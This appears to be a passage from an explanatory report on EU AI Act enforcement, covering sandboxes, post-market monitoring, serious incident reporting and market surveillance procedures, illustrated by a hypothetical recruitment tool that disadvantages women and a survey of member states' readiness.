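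Places will also be scarce. If all 27 states took 12 systems a year, as many as Spain started with, the total would be 324 a year, so most providers of high-risk systems would have to rely on what the authorities publish. They would benefit from a clear public answer to B's question about training data, but not from a confidential one. Authorities therefore have a strong reason to choose projects with widely shared legal problems and to press participants to agree to publication.

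### Do sandboxes lower protection?

An AI Act sandbox does not exempt a system from the requirements it will have to meet at launch, but sandboxes under other laws can exempt participants from some rules. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on a recommendation for regulatory sandboxes in general, which can offer temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation also calls for procedures to stop harmful experiments. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

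*Testbed Europe* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, makes a broader objection to the AI Act as a whole, arguing that constant experimentation makes the law less stable. Sandboxes contribute to this, because the authorities' annual reports can recommend changes to the Act. But those changes would still have to go through the normal legislative process, and rules that nobody revises in the light of experience can also fail to protect people.

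The more immediate danger is uneven supervision. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that providers might deliberately choose the least demanding sandbox. Mutual recognition makes this more tempting, because a report from a lenient authority has the same legal status everywhere. The implementing rules are meant to prevent this with common selection criteria and templates, from which authorities can depart only where strictly necessary. Notified bodies and inspectors can also give little weight to a report that describes weak tests, but only if it contains enough detail, such as sample sizes and error rates, to reveal the weakness.

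National authorities face the same conflict of roles as the AI Office, because they may later have to act against a product they helped to develop. They could have different staff inspect it, though a small authority may have only two or three people who understand such systems.

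## Market surveillance after launch

Once company B's recruitment tool is on sale, B must keep checking that it meets the requirements and report serious incidents. National authorities can inspect the tool, order B to correct it and, if necessary, ban it. These checks matter more because B did its own assessment of the tool.

### Monitoring the system in use

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. B might compare the shortlisting rates of men and women every month for each type of job. Where relevant, B must also examine how the tool interacts with other AI systems, such as an employer's program for scheduling interviews.

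B sets all this out in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical file. The Commission had to prescribe a template for the plan in a binding act by February 2026. The AI Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules start for recruitment tools. Providers of medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I can build the AI checks into their existing monitoring if this gives equivalent protection.

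B may find it hard to get the data. The tool produces scores, but only the employers know whom they hired, and they may not record applicants' ethnicity. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide but does not itself oblige them to provide it. B should therefore cover data sharing in its contracts with employers. Some employers will hesitate, since the data could expose discrimination by their own recruiters.

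### Reporting serious incidents

If a serious incident occurs, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The definition of a serious incident is the same as for models, but the deadlines are in the Act itself and bind every provider:

| Incident | Report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
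| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

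A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. If B's tool disadvantages women in three countries, B may have two days to report instead of fifteen. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the environment, public health and democratic institutions as examples of collective interests. The list omits discrimination in recruitment but is not exhaustive, so B would be wise to assume the shorter limit.

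Employers, as deployers, are often the first to notice a problem. They must inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, and then inform the authority. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the employer must take over the provider's duties, including reporting the problem. An employer with no technical staff would struggle to investigate the cause.

After reporting, B must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authority before altering the tool in a way that could hide the cause. The draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. B could save a copy of the faulty version, inform the authority and then switch off the function that caused the problem.

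### How much discrimination must a provider report?

Under Article 3(49), any infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights is a serious incident, even if the infringement is not serious. The European Commission reads this narrowly in its draft, under which providers would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

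The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. But the draft also describes reporting as an early warning system, and a biased tool may affect only a few dozen people before anyone notices a pattern. If the provider waits until many people are affected, the warning comes late. A better rule would require the provider to report a fault that is likely to recur in other customers' recruitment, even if the first employer had few applicants.

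Under the draft, a recruitment tool that filters out qualified women before a recruiter sees them has indirectly caused harm, even though the recruiter chose among the remaining applicants. The draft does not count harm that results from a user's unexpected error.

Article 73 also limits double reporting. If company F's software misses a tumour, F reports the error under the medical device rules. F uses the AI Act's procedure only for infringements of fundamental rights, which might include missing tumours far more often in one ethnic group. Energy companies and banks have similar exemptions where other EU laws already require equivalent reports.

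The Commission should have issued this guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The template has five sections, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Several lists of examples in the draft end in an ellipsis, so the Commission still had to finish the text as well as consider the comments.

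### When these duties begin

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the reporting duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The AI Omnibus did not expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73, but those articles have no effect until the definition of high-risk systems applies, so the bank's dates are right in practice.

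The exemption for systems already on sale also covers monitoring and reporting. If B launches its tool just before the December date, it has no duty under the Act to monitor for discrimination or report it until the tool's design changes significantly. Applicants could still rely on equality and data protection law, but the authorities would not have incident reports to alert them to the discrimination.

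### What an authority can demand

The amended Article 74 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the provider used to train, validate and test it. Where appropriate, the provider must make the data available remotely. The authorities may ask only for what they strictly need and must delete it afterwards.

Market surveillance authorities also have the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, such as carrying out unannounced inspections and buying samples under a false identity. An inspector could subscribe to B's tool in the name of an invented company and submit 1,000 pairs of fictitious applications, identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. If the tool consistently scored the women's applications lower, the authority would have strong evidence of bias without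 asking B for anything.

An authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. For a tool like B's, the code would probably reveal little about bias, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. Article 74 does not mention parameters, although notified bodies can examine them as a last resort. An authority could argue that its general power to demand technical data covers them, but B does not have the parameters of company A's model, so the authority would have to ask the AI Office for information about that model.

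### How equality bodies take part

Each member state has also named public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Under Article 77, these bodies can obtain documents on Annex III systems if they need them for their work. If the documents do not show whether a system has infringed someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

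The AI Omnibus changed how equality bodies get documents. An equality body now asks the market surveillance authority, which must provide what it has and, if necessary, request the rest from the provider or deployer. This spares the provider or deployer from answering several authorities separately. It also makes the equality body depend on the market surveillance authority, which must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. A delay could matter in a discrimination case, because time limits for legal claims may be short.

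### A recruitment tool that disadvantages women

Suppose B launches its tool in January 2028 and sells it in Spain, Ireland and eight other member states. In March a large retailer in Madrid compares the tool's results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and finds that it shortlisted 48% of the men and 36% of the women. The margin of error on this 12-point gap is about four percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

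Leaving aside public holidays, the case might proceed like this:

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The retailer finds the gap and informs B and the Spanish authority |
| 3 March | B sends a first report, assuming that the two-day limit applies |
| 10 March | Last day for the authority to take its first measures |
| 11 April | The authority completes its evaluation and sends B a draft order |
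| 2 May | The authority orders B to correct the tool |
| 23 May | The longest possible deadline for the correction expires |
| 30 May | Spain bans sales of the tool and notifies the Commission and the other states |
| 25 August | The Irish authority objects |
| 30 August | Last day for objections |
| 30 November | Last day for the Commission's decision |

**Evaluation.** Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check it against all the Act's requirements, not just the one that caused the complaint. The Spanish authority must also inform the equality body and cooperate with it. Together they find that B's test data was not representative, because B tested the tool only on applications for office jobs and the retailer was recruiting warehouse staff. For the warehouse jobs, the tool gave low scores to people with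 employment gaps, many of them women who had taken parental leave. The evaluation takes about a month in this example but could easily take much longer, since Article 79 sets no deadline for it.

**Order to correct.** Before the authority issues an order, B normally has at least ten working days to comment. The authority can then require B to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. That is hardly enough time to collect new data, retrain the tool and test it again, but B could comply by switching off the ranking for warehouse jobs until it has a better version. The correction has to cover all ten countries, not just Spain.

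**National restriction.** B refuses, arguing that its instructions recommend the tool for office jobs only. The authority must then restrict or ban the tool in Spain. It sends the Commission and the other member states a description of the fault, the risk, the restriction or ban, and B's arguments.

If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified, and the authorities in the other nine countries must also restrict the tool without undue delay. In the example, the Irish authority agrees with B about the instructions and objects, which starts the procedure in Article 81.

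**The Commission's decision.** The Commission consults Spain and B, evaluates the ban and decides whether it is justified. It has six months from Spain's notification, so the Irish objection in late August leaves it about three months. If it finds the ban justified, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures; otherwise, Spain must lift the ban. If it finds that B followed a harmonised standard that was itself inadequate, it also reviews the standard.

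The procedure takes nine months from the retailer's discovery to the decision. The tool is unavailable in Spain from 30 May, but employers elsewhere may keep using it unless their own authorities act sooner. The periods are much shorter for prohibited AI, such as systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Other states then have 30 days to object, and the Commission has 60 days to decide.

None of this reopens the rejected applications either. A woman whom the tool ranked too low can ask the employer under Article 86 to explain what part the tool played in the decision, and she can sue under equality law. The authority's findings would help her if she learned of them.

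Even a system that meets every requirement can cause harm. If B had tested the tool properly and the gap had appeared anyway, the authority could still order B to remove the risk under Article 82, after consulting the equality body. Article 83 covers simpler faults, such as a missing CE marking, declaration or registration. The authority sets a deadline to fix them and restricts the system if the provider does nothing.

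### Providers that wrongly call a system harmless

Some providers will avoid the conformity assessment by relying on the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. Suppose company H registers a tool as one that only prepares applications for human review, but the tool also gives each applicant a "suitability score". This is profiling, so H cannot use the exemption.

Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt the classification checks it against the Act and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it orders H to meet all the requirements by a deadline it sets. If H does not comply, the authority must restrict the tool. The procedure for notifying other states and dealing with objections is the same as in B's case.

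H faces a fine if it misses the deadline. It also faces one if it deliberately misclassified the tool to escape the rules, even if it corrects the classification immediately. The authority would have to prove this intention, perhaps from internal emails or sales material promoting the score. H's written reasoning is also useful evidence, because a careful but mistaken analysis points to an honest error more than two sentences written the day before launch would.

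Authorities can use the EU database to choose which tools to check. They could start with the employment entries and compare each with the provider's website. This would take a few minutes per tool and catch careless providers, but not those that describe their products cautiously everywhere.

### When the AI Office takes the authority's place

If a provider sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the tool, and the provider reports serious incidents to the Office. The new paragraph on these reports requires the Office to pass the information on to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the tool discriminates against applicants in Portugal, the Office must inform the Irish authority, but the paragraph does not require it to inform the Portuguese one.

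The Office has the powers of a national authority and some additional ones. It can inspect A's offices, with a national judge's permission where national law requires it, and order A to preserve documents. It can also accept binding commitments. If A does not obey, the Office can make it pay up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

The Office must also publish its binding commitments and its decisions that a company has broken the rules, naming the company. It must notify national authorities before restricting a system in their countries, but they have no three-month period to object. A dangerous tool from A could therefore be removed from the whole EU faster than one from B.

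### Which member states are ready

These procedures need functioning authorities in every country. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), reports eight national contact points in March 2026. This figure made the situation look somewhat worse than it was, because Denmark, Finland and Hungary had already appointed authorities but were not on the European Commission's list.

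The tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu, last updated on 17 June 2026, looks at the authorities themselves:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both types of authority appointed | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One appointed, or plans announced | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
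| None appointed | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The number of countries in the first row has probably grown since then. Poland's lower house adopted a law in June, and Germany's law cleared the upper house in July. All 27 states have named their bodies for fundamental rights, and the number ranges from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that have not appointed authorities. Even if a state then appoints one, that authority may not be able to test a recruitment tool. Article 70 requires permanent staff with expertise in areas including AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, states must report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff. The next reports are due on 2 August 2027, four months before the rules on recruitment tools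 begin, which leaves little time to hire if the reports show a shortage.

As of early December 2026, no national authority seems to have announced a decision under the Act. In October, Euronews described the incidents at AI laboratories as the first enforcement test of the rules, but those incidents concern the Commission's supervision of models. The lack of national cases is not yet a sign of weak enforcement, because the authorities can enforce mainly the prohibitions and the transparency rules, and have been able to do so for only four months.

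### One agency or many

Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023. It is the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority, although sectoral bodies also take part in supervision. Cyprus is even more centralised, since its Commissioner of Communications is the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the contact point.

Ireland has given market surveillance to 15 existing bodies. A minister was initially the point of contact, and a new National AI Office was due to take over that role by August 2026. Finland also relies on existing regulators, such as those for energy, transport and medicines. A Dutch bill would divide the work among ten regulators.

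A central agency can build a team that knows how to test AI. If a small country can hire only twelve machine-learning specialists, one agency can employ them all, but 15 separate bodies could not have one each. Companies and applicants also know whom to contact. But the specialists may know little about hospitals or power grids. A medicines regulator, for example, is more likely to notice that F's tests left out the patients whose tumours are hardest to see.

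The sectoral model works less well for systems used in more than one sector. If a university used B's tool to select both students and staff, an education regulator and an employment regulator might each leave the case to the other, or reach different conclusions about the same software. A reasonable compromise is to keep the sectoral bodies but have them share a central testing team. Ireland's planned office could provide one, if it gets technical staff and does more than forward correspondence.

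Most member states did not give their data protection authorities the main role in market surveillance, mainly because the Act concerns a market for products and not only personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions under the Act, noted that many early commentators had seen its appointment as a model for the member states. Luxembourg's draft law does give the main role to its data protection commission.

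### The risk of uneven enforcement

Because arrangements differ so much between countries, B might face a strict inspection in one country and none in another. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that officials acknowledge there is no quick solution and hope that the single points of contact and stronger coordination at EU level will help.

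Marcelin compares the Act with the EU's data protection law, which requires national authorities to cooperate on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop". The authority in the country of a company's main office usually leads the case and deals with the company. The AI Act has no such lead authority for B's tool. One advantage is that B cannot escape supervision by moving its head office to a country with a passive regulator, because Spain can act against the tool wherever B is based.

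The procedure in Articles 79 and 81 also settles disagreements over restrictions that an authority has imposed. The procedure can help correct excessive enforcement, but it does nothing if no authority acts. Ireland can object to a Spanish ban, but it cannot use Article 81 to challenge Spain's failure to investigate. If B sold its tool only in a country whose authority had no AI specialists, nobody might ever test it.

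Several tools could help weaker authorities:

- Authorities can investigate jointly with each other or with the Commission, and the AI Office helps to coordinate the work.
- They can call on experts from the Scientific Panel, though they may have to pay for them.
- The Commission must designate testing facilities that can also give authorities technical advice.

Joint investigations would be especially useful for detecting discrimination. Suppose the true gap between men and women is four percentage points, and each of five small countries has records for 500 men and 500 women. The margin of error in each country is about six points, so none of them could reliably detect the gap alone. Combining the records reduces the margin to below three points, which is enough to detect it. However, Article 74(11) provides for joint investigations into types of system "found to present a serious risk"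 in at least two countries. Read strictly, this requires the authorities to find the risk before they can combine their evidence. They would do better to share data informally and early, as far as confidentiality rules allow.

The authorities meet under the AI Board, but the Board can neither give them more staff nor order them to open a case. It could make neglect more visible by publishing how many systems each country has tested and how many failed. A country that had inspected no recruitment tools in a year would then face pressure to explain why.

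A permanent EU agency could do more, but member states would have to fund it and give up some control. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess by 2 August 2029 whether such an agency is necessary. By then the rules for recruitment tools will have applied for 20 months, and those for medical devices for only a year.
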